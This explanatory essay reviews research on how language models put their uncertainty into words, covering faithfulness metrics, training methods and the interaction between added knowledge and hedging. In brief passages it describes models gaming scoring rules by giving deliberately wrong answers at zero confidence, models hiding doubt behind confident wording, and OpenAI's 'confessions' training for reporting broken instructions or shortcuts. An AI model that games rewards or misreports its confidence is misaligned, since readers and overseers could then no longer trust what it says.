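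The three estimates gave different results for the same reasoning. Decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the estimate based only on token probabilities, but at just 0.10 with the one based on repeated continuations. The sizes of the gaps are also partly arbitrary, because they depend on how the researchers scaled the token-probability estimate. That estimate has no natural upper limit, so they divided it by eight, a number they chose after looking at typical values, and capped the result at 1.

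The paper's clearest result comes from two ordinary assistants and versions of the same models that other researchers trained further on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows results for graduate-level questions, based on the estimate that includes activations.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original assistant | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
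| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original assistant | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

After the extra training, the models wrote much longer reasoning, with more hesitation and self-correction, even though their internal confidence rose slightly. Prompts asking for more faithful wording barely changed the average score.

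These results apply only partly to short factual answers. A phrase like "wait, let me check" can be a way of working through a problem, and someone who sees only the final answer may never read it. Yona and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found reasoning models express their confidence better. Those findings don't necessarily conflict with Gani and colleagues' results, which came from scoring the reasoning, not the final answer.

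### Answers that change from day to day

Most people ask a chatbot a question only once, so they can't tell whether its answer would change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID. Their five criteria included consistency and transparency, and transparency included whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty.

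Many of the answers were accurate and reliable. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current and describing rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

An answer that omits a necessary caveat is misleading, but it isn't necessarily unfaithful. If a chatbot gives the same outdated figure every day, its unhedged wording matches its consistent answers, and the error is an honest mistake. A figure that changes from one day to the next is better evidence of hidden doubt, though a software update or a new web page could also cause the change. A test of faithful expression in this setting would have to check whether chatbots hedged more on the questions where their answers varied.

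### Why models sound surer than their samples

Yona and colleagues attribute the plain wording partly to the text from which base models learn, much of which sounds authoritative and rarely expresses doubt. An encyclopedia writer can look up a birthplace and then state it outright. A model that imitates this style will also state a birthplace outright, even if it names three different towns when asked repeatedly. The experiment with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supports this explanation, because models trained on hesitant text began to sound hesitant even though their confidence had not fallen.

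The training that turns a base model into an assistant can also change the model's confidence. According to Yona and colleagues, standard methods tend to concentrate probability on the answers the model already favours. Suppose a base model gives Lübeck a probability of 0.6, Kiel 0.3 and Rostock 0.1. After training, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, even though the model has learned nothing new about Marwede. Yona and colleagues cite several studies that found assistants more overconfident than their base models, and Nakkiran and colleagues found the same.

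An authoritative tone makes a model less faithful by widening the gap between its words and its confidence. Concentrating the probabilities narrows that gap, because the model's confidence rises to match its words. Overconfidence from later training therefore helps explain why a model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, but not why its faithfulness scores are low.

### A higher score without more knowledge

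The main objection to the measure is that, as mentioned earlier, training can make a model's samples agree without correcting its errors. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions in a decisive tone, with a confidence of 0.6 in each answer, and gets 60 right. Its average faithfulness is 0.6. Further training then makes its samples agree 95% of the time, but it still gets the same 60 questions right. Its average faithfulness rises to 0.95, and its 40 overstated errors become honest mistakes.

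Sorting answers by confidence protects against this only partly. If the new confidences were spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, the model's cMFG would be about 0.55, with the empty bins filled with 0.5, but its cMFG* would be 0.95. On competition mathematics, the original Qwen2.5 7B assistant had a cMFG* of 0.91 because it was nearly always both decisive (0.97) and internally confident (0.94). Whether its answers were right did not affect the score.

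The objection is inferred from the formula and the effects of later training. Yona and colleagues don't raise it in this form, but they recognise the underlying problem. They write that the base model often best captures what a model knows, and they call for training methods that preserve its uncertainty.

The same example shows how faithful expression can conflict with calibration. After the extra training, "almost certainly" is faithful to the model's samples, but "probably" would better describe answers that are right 60% of the time. If the developer teaches the model to say "probably", its words become better calibrated but less faithful. *MetaFaith* reports that, in practice, methods designed to match confidence to accuracy can make expression less faithful.

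Gani and colleagues tested a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on an exam of expert-level questions, and it got only 6% of the answers right. Its average decisiveness was 0.68, and its average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.73 on all three estimates. On average, its words matched its confidence well, but both were far too high for its accuracy. The comparison with accuracy is imperfect because the researchers measured confidence in each reasoning step, and many steps can be sound even when the final answer is wrong.

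If a model's intrinsic confidence is calibrated, words that match that confidence will also match its accuracy. Liu and Cohan found some evidence that words can do both. For several models, the typical confidence behind a phrase was higher on question sets where the model was more accurate, with correlations above 0.6.

Reporting the Brier score as well would expose the problem. It is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In the example with 100 questions, it worsens from 0.24 to 0.36 as faithfulness rises from 0.6 to 0.95. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues report Brier scores for intrinsic confidence alongside cMFG*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.15 and GPT-5 scored 0.19, so Gemini, whose wording was more faithful, also had the more accurate confidence on these questions.

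### What readers make of a hedge

A hedge that matches the model's confidence is useful only if it changes how people treat the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, readers were better at judging whether the answers were correct.

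In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) found that first-person expressions of doubt, such as the one in the title, made people less likely to agree with the system's answers and more accurate in their own. Impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect. Yona, Aharoni and Geva cite this study as evidence that hedges can reduce overreliance on language models. But if a model's hedges are unrelated to its confidence, they will make readers distrust right answers as readily as wrong ones.

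People also interpret hedges differently. Liu and Cohan note that a phrase's meaning varies with context, language and culture, but the judge gives each sentence a single number. One reader may take "probably" to mean almost certain and another to mean barely more likely than not, so a response that is faithful for the average reader can still mislead both.

A numerical score also leaves out the reason for the doubt. Yona and colleagues want models to distinguish "It depends on what you meant by X" from "I do not recall X", though both might get the same decisiveness score. A reader can respond to the first by clarifying the question and to the second by looking up the answer.

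One objection is that users prefer decisive answers, which may be partly why training produces them. Frequent hedges can be tiresome and may make a capable model seem incompetent. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal doesn't cover creative work, where invention is welcome, and that in longer texts a model can flag one doubtful date or line of code without qualifying everything else.

Readers' reactions to hedging also depend on the wording. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues asked people to compare hedged responses that used varied phrases suited to the context with ones that used repetitive phrases. People found the varied responses more helpful in 95% of comparisons. Both sets were hedged, so this doesn't show that people would choose a hedged answer over a plain one.

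The reply about longer texts is weaker for short factual questions, where a hedge qualifies the entire answer. A faithful model would still answer most everyday questions plainly, because its samples agree on them. It would hedge mostly on questions about people like Marwede, where a decisive answer might please the reader but would often be wrong.

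## Can a model be trained to state its limits?

Suppose a developer wants a model to admit that it doesn't know where Ilse Marwede was born. The obvious method is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, such as the question paired with the reply "I don't know". That example suits a model that never learned her birthplace, but it teaches a model that did learn it to deny something it knows. Training on the correct answer, "Lübeck", instead teaches a model that never learned the fact to answer as if it had.

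Yona and colleagues call this difficulty the "bootstrapping paradox". Base models rarely express doubt, so they need examples to learn how. But the examples are fixed, while the right amount of doubt depends on what a particular model knows, which changes during training. An example that is accurate when training starts can be wrong by the time it ends.

### Labels made before training

An early method fitted the training examples to what the model could already answer. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every training question once. They then trained it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. After this training, the model answers a question and then completes "I am" with "sure" or "unsure".

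They tested three early open-weight models on two question sets, using a score that rises when a model's most confident answers are correct. Their method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest gain was from 52 to 69 out of 100, but six of the ten gains were smaller than one point.

One answer per question is a weak basis for a label, since a lucky guess counts as knowledge. A variant asked each question ten times and labelled the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure", which generally worked better. Both versions set the labels once, before training. Training on an example that pairs Marwede's birthplace with "I am unsure" may teach the model her birthplace, which would make the label out of date.

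### Labels made during training

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps checking what the model knows as it trains. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to each question several times and a program scores the responses. Training then makes responses that scored above the average for that question more likely.

A natural scoring rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model tries a hard question eight times, giving six wrong answers and abstaining twice. The average score is −0.75, so abstaining scores above average. Gao and colleagues found that groups of tries containing only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common kind from which a model could learn about abstaining. Early in training, these groups pushed models to abstain before they had found many right answers. In the worst runs, the model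 abstained on everything, so all its tries scored the same and it stopped learning.

KARL's scores depend on whether any of the tries was right:

| | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one try is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No try is right | – | +1 | −1 |

If the model learns a fact during training, its attempts start to include right answers, and the score for abstaining changes automatically. To keep the model from abstaining too often early in training, the first stage scores half the questions with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The second stage uses the table for every question.

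The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. The version of R-Tuning in this test replaced the answers to uncertain questions with "I don't know".

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt to abstain if uncertain | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 for right and 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
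| Reinforcement learning, fixed scores of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL gives more right answers than the untrained model and 70% fewer wrong ones. But the third row shows that the same model can learn to answer 56.3% of the questions correctly. Compared with that version, KARL gives about a quarter fewer right answers and 62% fewer wrong ones. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of about 0.76 could achieve the same reductions by abstaining when its confidence is low. The comparison is rough because it involves two separately trained models, but 0.76 is well within the range that Yona and colleagues found for existing confidence signals. KARL teaches the model to use its uncertainty, but there is little sign that the model is unusually good at telling its right answers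 from its wrong ones.

KARL also handles partial knowledge badly. If a model names Marwede's birthplace correctly one time in five, it has an 83% chance of at least one right answer in eight tries. When at least one is right, KARL penalises "I don't know" as heavily as the wrong town, so the model learns to guess. A hedged answer would be better, but KARL has no score for one.

### Why a squared penalty rewards honesty

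Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a numerical confidence with each answer. The model scores one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. They then subtract a Brier penalty, the squared difference between the stated confidence and that score.

Let p be the true chance that the answer is right and q the confidence the model states. The penalty is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected penalty is

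p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The number the model states doesn't affect the last term, and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p. If the answer "Lübeck" has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

Squaring the difference between confidence and outcome is essential. Without it, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so it would do best by claiming certainty.

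With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% and lose nothing. The point for a right answer closes this loophole. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right has an expected score of p − p(1 − p), or p². That is 0.49 for Lübeck with p = 0.7 and 0.04 for Kiel with p = 0.2, so the model scores best on average by giving its most likely answer.

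Some other penalties reward honest confidence levels but leave the loophole open. One common penalty uses the logarithm of the stated confidence and has no upper limit. If a right answer earns one point, a model under this penalty would score better by giving a deliberately absurd answer at 0% confidence whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Its chance of being right about people like Marwede would often be lower than that.

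Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, which come with paragraphs to read. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model had to recognise when information was missing. The table compares their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

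| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | With Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The method nearly eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The HotpotQA result is only indirect evidence about recalling facts, because the model could read the relevant text. The other six test sets include TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which provide no text, but also mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

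Discrimination improved much less than calibration. The model's AUROC is still slightly below 0.71. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to discard about half its right answers to reach a low error rate.

### Truth or the model's own confidence?

Damani and colleagues train a model's stated confidence to match the accuracy of its answers, which requires questions with known answers. Faithful expression instead means matching stated confidence to the model's intrinsic confidence, which a developer can estimate without knowing the right answers.

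Training a model to match the truth conflicts with training it to match its own confidence when it gives the same answer each time it is sampled but is often wrong. If 40 of 100 such answers are wrong, training towards truth teaches the model to hedge on all 100, which warns readers about the honest mistakes but casts equal doubt on the 60 right answers. Training towards the model's own confidence teaches it to state all 100 without warning readers that any might be wrong.

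In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) defend the second target by separating two tasks. They think earlier training should make a model's beliefs accurate, and their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, should only make the model express those beliefs. They acknowledge that a model trained this way can still be confidently wrong.

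They prepare the examples in four steps:

- Draw ten answers to each training question from the model.
- For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
- Convert that share to a phrase, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 or "certain" for more than 0.90.
- Have another language model work the phrase into the answer.

They then fine-tune the model on all ten hedged answers. If seven of the ten name Lübeck, two name Kiel and one names Rostock, then each Lübeck answer agrees with six of the other nine, a share of 0.67, so all seven are worded as "likely". Because the towns keep their original proportions, training should change how the model words its answers without changing how often it gives each one. This limits the stale-label problem, because the labels stay accurate as long as the model's confidence doesn't change.

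Because none of the other nine answers names Rostock, the scale trains the model to write that it is "impossible" that Marwede was born there. But the fact that a model rarely names a town isn't evidence that she was born elsewhere, and "I don't know" would serve a reader better. On PopQA, one trained model rated 54% of its own answers "impossible" or "almost impossible".

Training raised the faithfulness score (cMFG) of that model, OLMo 2 13B, from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the untrained model to hedge had raised it only to 0.58. The new score is only slightly above the 0.75 that a model can get by always expressing 50% confidence. But the trained model's phrases varied considerably, so its score did not come from repeating one hedge. Its remaining mistakes often involved expressing doubt about answers it strongly favoured.

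After Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on the three sets of questions that Eikema and colleagues tested. The method did less well when Liu, Caciularu and colleagues later tested it on ten tasks, including mathematics. Qwen3 8B became more faithful, but its accuracy dropped from 55% to 38%.

### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu, Yona and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the confidence scores and leave the choice of words to a later step. They first fine-tune a model to write a score after every sentence. It might write "Ilse Marwede was a botanist" with a score of 0.95, then "She was born in Lübeck" with a score of 0.9.

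The model then writes 32 responses to each training question. These responses are both graded and used to estimate the model's intrinsic confidence, so the target changes as the model does. The reward is a weighted sum that depends mainly on how closely the scores match intrinsic confidence. It also includes accuracy, calibration and correct formatting, partly to keep the model from becoming more faithful but less accurate.

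The metacognitive part is an additional question. After each response, the model predicts what share of its scores are faithful, meaning within 0.1 of its intrinsic confidence. If its intrinsic confidence is 1 for the botanist sentence and 0.6 for Lübeck, only the first score is faithful, so the true share is 0.5. The accuracy of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted share − true share)²

A prediction of 0.5 gives a Z of 1, and an overoptimistic prediction of 0.9 gives 0.84. If the faithfulness part of a response's reward is above the group's average, the researchers multiply the excess by 1 + Z. An excess of 0.2 becomes 0.4 with the correct prediction and 0.37 with the overoptimistic one. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no extra weight, so good self-judgement can't make up for badly chosen scores.

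The researchers also use the model's self-judgement to choose training questions. Before training, the model answers each candidate question and rates how well its words match its confidence. The researchers then train it on the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

In the last step, a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, receives the response along with suitable phrases for each score and rewrites the response in a style that fits the context. A developer can therefore change the style without retraining the first model. But the trained model produces only the scores and depends on the second model to put them into words.

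The table shows average results over ten sets of questions, using cMFG*, the revised measure of faithfulness. Here, "ordinary reinforcement learning" means the same training without the extra weight for self-judgement.

| Model | Training | cMFG* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% |
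| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.54 | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | With metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% |

Putting the scores into words barely changed these results, giving 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Accuracy rose for both models, but ordinary reinforcement learning raised it about as much, so the gain probably came from the reward for right answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly for Qwen because the improvement did not carry over well to other datasets. Qwen scored 0.75 on PopQA, its training set, but only 0.20 on one of the others.

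It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from self-judgement. The extra weight never falls below 1 and is close to 2 whenever the model predicts its faithfulness reasonably well, so it also makes faithfulness count for more relative to the other parts of the reward. A run that doubled the weight on faithfulness regardless of self-judgement would separate the two effects, which a comparison with no extra weight can't do.

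For Llama, too, stated scores matched the model's samples better after metacognitive feedback than after ordinary reinforcement learning, but the samples were a worse guide to the truth. The Brier score of its intrinsic confidence, where lower is better, improved from 0.33 to 0.26 with metacognitive feedback and to 0.20 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the main run trained them only on PopQA. Separate runs on three other datasets, including one of mathematics problems, reached 0.80 or 0.81, so the method doesn't depend on PopQA. But none of the test sets was entirely new to the models, because the first stage, which taught them to write scores, used examples from all ten.

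### Adding the hedges afterwards

A developer can also edit a model's answers without retraining the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), several language models first rate how confident an answer sounds. A formula fitted to questions with known answers then corrects the rating. If answers that sound 90% sure are right only 65% of the time, the formula lowers a rating of 0.9 to about 0.65. A program looks up phrases that readers would take to express the corrected level of confidence, and another language model rewrites the answer with them.

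Yeh and colleagues track both the average rating and how much the ratings disagree, to allow for differences between readers. Across five models and three sets of questions, they report improvements of up to 66% in "faithfulness" and 58% in calibration, on the same kinds of questions they used to fit the correction. They define faithfulness as how little the truth would surprise someone who believed the model's wording. A model therefore scores well when its wording agrees with the facts, as in Damani and colleagues' method, rather than with its own samples.

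The correction normally keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model sounds equally sure of everything, correcting its tone will add the same hedge to every answer. For such a model, it would be better to base the correction on how much sampled answers agree. The developer would also need to refit the correction whenever an update changed how often the model was right.

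### Confessing to errors

Another approach is to let the model answer as usual and then ask it to admit any faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare the confession to an anonymous tip line. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward its original answer earned. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives follow-up results and discusses the method's limitations.

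Yona and colleagues say the original study (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) found that this ability did not transfer to factual errors. They take this as evidence that a model can't report errors it can't represent internally.

Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. A model that ignored an instruction can often find the evidence by comparing the instruction with its response, but if it names the wrong town as Marwede's birthplace, nothing in the conversation reveals the mistake. An honest mistake would be especially hard to confess because the model would give the same answer again. An overstated error should be easier, since the model could admit it was unsure without knowing it was wrong. The failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence against training a model to report doubt, especially since Damani and colleagues had some success training for it directly.

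### Does the model sense its doubt or copy a style?

In Gao and colleagues' tests, R-Tuning led a model to imitate expressions of doubt. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 81.7% of a set of multiple-choice science questions correctly and almost never abstained. After R-Tuning on Natural Questions, it abstained on 87.8% of the science questions, most of which it had been able to answer, and answered only 10.3% correctly. With KARL, it answered 80.0% of the same set correctly and abstained on 9.1%, so its abstentions seem to depend more on what it can answer.

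Eikema and colleagues' model does more than hedge on every rare name, which would be a subtler kind of imitation. It hedges differently on different answers to the same question. When asked who directed the film *Anything Else*, it called Woody Allen "very likely" in one sample and another name "almost impossible" in another. A rule based only on the question could not produce both ratings, but a rule based on how famous the answer is could, since Woody Allen is a well-known director.

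Liu, Caciularu and colleagues found that their models became better at predicting their own faithfulness during training. The models may simply have learned how often they are faithful overall. Once about 90% of a model's scores are faithful, it can predict 0.9 every time and be nearly right without examining any particular response. The researchers note that better self-assessment on one task is not the same as broad metacognitive awareness.

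Yona and colleagues list three kinds of test that could help. In concept injection, researchers add a known pattern to a model's activations and check whether its reports change accordingly. In strategic games, the model does better if it can judge its own confidence and act on it. Cross-model tests check whether a model's statements describe that model better than they describe other models.

Comparing models could work well as a test for rare facts. Suppose one model answers "Lübeck" in all ten tries, while a second gives six different towns. If both express the same degree of doubt, at least one of them is not reporting its own state. The test must use questions on which the models differ. Aijaz and colleagues found that models from different families lack many of the same facts, so a general sense of what is obscure would produce fairly suitable hedges for almost any model.

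Researchers could also teach a model new facts and see whether its hedging changes. They could take 200 equally obscure botanists whose birthplaces the model hasn't learned and teach it the birthplaces of 100 of them, without giving it any new examples of hedging. If the model's hedging reflects its own state of knowledge, it should begin to answer plainly about those 100 and continue to hedge about the others. If it has only learned to hedge on obscure names, it will treat all 200 alike and still hedge about the 100 birthplaces it has been taught.

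## Do more knowledge and better-stated limits work together?

Yona and colleagues' case for pursuing both remedies rests on four premises:

- Training on more facts moves the knowledge boundary outwards, so a model answers more questions correctly.
- Some questions will always lie beyond the boundary, because a model has a finite number of parameters and the world has far more facts than they can hold.
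- Near the boundary, a model often has low intrinsic confidence, which it can put into words without knowing whether its answer is true.
- Where a model is confident and wrong, it has no doubt to express, so only more knowledge will correct the error.

They conclude that each remedy deals with errors the other leaves, and that a knowledgeable model aware of its own doubt is "strictly better than either capability alone". The last premise is too strong for errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer. The conclusion also depends on a developer being able to apply one remedy without undoing the other.

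### A thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It is sure and right on 450, unsure and right on 150, sure and wrong on 100, and unsure and wrong on 300. If it never hedges, all 400 wrong answers are confident errors. If it hedges faithfully, it marks as uncertain the 450 answers it is unsure of, which leaves 100 confident errors but also casts doubt on 150 right answers. Now suppose that more knowledge turns half of each wrong group into sure and right answers.

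| | Right answers | Right answers with a hedge | Wrong answers | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 600 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Faithful hedging | 600 | 150 | 400 | 100 |
| More knowledge | 800 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Both | 800 | 150 | 200 | 50 |

Of the original model's 400 confident errors, hedging alone prevents 300 and more knowledge alone prevents 200. These overlap by 150 errors, so together the two remedies prevent 350 and leave 50, an eighth of the original total. Because of the overlap, hedging prevents only 150 confident errors in the more knowledgeable model. The remedies are complementary because each prevents errors that the other misses, but neither makes the other more effective.

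More knowledge also changes what a reader can infer from a hedge or its absence. With hedging alone, 100 of the 550 unhedged answers are wrong, or 18%. With both remedies, 50 of 700 are wrong, or 7%. But the share of hedged answers that are wrong also falls, from 67% to 50%, so a hedge becomes a weaker sign that an answer is wrong.

The example assumes that the model learns new facts without losing old ones and that its hedges change to match what it knows, but either assumption can be wrong.

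### Learning new facts can disturb old ones

Gekhman and colleagues devised their SliCK labels to study what happens when a developer fine-tunes a model on facts it doesn't know. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on equal-sized sets of questions with different shares of Unknown facts, then tested it on other questions. The training set did not contain the answers to the test questions, so a fall in accuracy meant that the model had become worse at using what it already knew. They count any factual error as a hallucination, whether or not the model sounds sure.

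The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the training facts were Unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0% after a few passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned every example, and its accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. When all the training facts were Unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% over the same period, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on the facts the model had originally known best.

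Across all the mixtures, a simple formula described the results fairly well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of Known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for Unknown facts. With an even mix of Known and Unknown facts, U rises from 0 to 0.5 as the model learns all the Unknown ones, which lowers the predicted accuracy by about 4.2 points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations.

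Stopping training early or removing the Unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the Unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and extended training no longer reduced that accuracy. It answered about 36% of all test questions correctly and 22% wrongly, compared with 43% and 57% for the model trained on the facts themselves. This protects old knowledge but gives up on teaching new facts, since an example that trains a model to say it doesn't know where Ilse Marwede was born can't also teach it her birthplace.

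### Can developers avoid the damage?

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but later researchers found the same effect in others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models on 8,000 facts the models knew and 8,000 they didn't. They held out other facts the models knew well to test them on. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts.

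The researchers reduced the loss to about 2 points with a method called self-distillation. They froze a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then trained the model further with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. The model still learned almost as many new facts as before. Updating only the model's attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned only about 1% of the new ones.

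The cause of the damage matters for Yona and colleagues' argument. Gekhman and colleagues suggested that a model trained on facts it doesn't know learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. If so, adding knowledge this way would directly undermine the model's honesty about its limits. The later researchers tested this by teaching the Qwen model the country of each of a set of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model had no basis for either set of answers, so a habit of guessing should have done similar harm in both cases. But after a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes.

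The researchers conclude that the new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. In another test with 10,000 facts, the loss rose from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and then 10.3 as they made the names less like codes. A habit of guessing might still play a part, since a model could learn to guess about names but not about codes. But forgetting seems to be the main problem, and developers can prevent most of it with self-distillation.

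Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented people to control exactly which facts were new. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. When every fact of one type was new, such as all the universities, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a small number of new facts did serious damage if the training set contained no known facts of the same type. After this training, the model gave less weight to the name in the question, which it needs to look up the right fact. Putting known facts at the end of training largely repaired the damage. When these made up a fifth of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

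In the example with 1,000 questions, a 15-point loss would turn about 68 of the 450 confident, correct answers into errors. If the model were confident in these errors, applying both remedies would leave about 118 confident errors, more than the 100 left by hedging alone. A 2-point loss would leave only about 59. These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether a model would be confident in its new errors or could learn to hedge them.

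They also concern fine-tuning, but models acquire most of their factual knowledge in the first stage of training. A developer can add facts at that stage and use later stages mainly to teach the model how to use them. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Llama 3's developers took this approach, matching their fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew.

### Is a larger model's boundary harder to read?

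More knowledge could also interfere with hedging if it made a model's remaining gaps harder to detect. Evidence from confidence signals is mixed. Aijaz and colleagues trained probes that did worse on larger models, though size may not have been the cause. But the stated confidence of a newer, more knowledgeable Gemma model separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of an older model of similar size.

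*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some of these questions contain a false assumption or leave out necessary details, and others have no known answer. The researchers counted a response as abstaining if it admitted ignorance, added a suitable caveat or pointed out the problem. Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on how often a model abstained when it should have.

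More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining. They abstained more often on mathematics problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since their training. A model that had learned the old answer may have been more likely to give it. The tests mostly concern faulty questions, not obscure facts, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the results give no reason to expect that making a model larger will by itself make it better at stating its limits.

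### Do hedges go stale?

A hedge can also become outdated when the model learns the fact in question. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Between training steps 100 and 300, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3%. If a developer had labelled each question at step 100 by whether the model needed to search, at least 11.6% of the labels would have been wrong by step 300.

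In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose the model keeps hedging every question it was originally unsure about. It would now hedge 300 right answers instead of 150, and two-thirds of its hedges would be on true statements. It would still make only 50 confident errors, so readers would lose information but would not be misled more often. Forgetting is more dangerous, because a model that had learned to state a fact plainly might still sound sure after forgetting it.

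A developer can avoid both problems by retesting the model's knowledge after each round of training. Retesting is unnecessary if the model's hedges depend on its current confidence instead of a fixed list of topics, which is why Yona and colleagues favor training models to detect their own uncertainty.

### What does longer reasoning add?

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. If doing so let them recall every fact, they would have little need to state their limits.

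In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 short factual questions and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Reasoning increased this share for every model, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Most of the questions needed only one fact, so the models can't have gained much from breaking them into steps.

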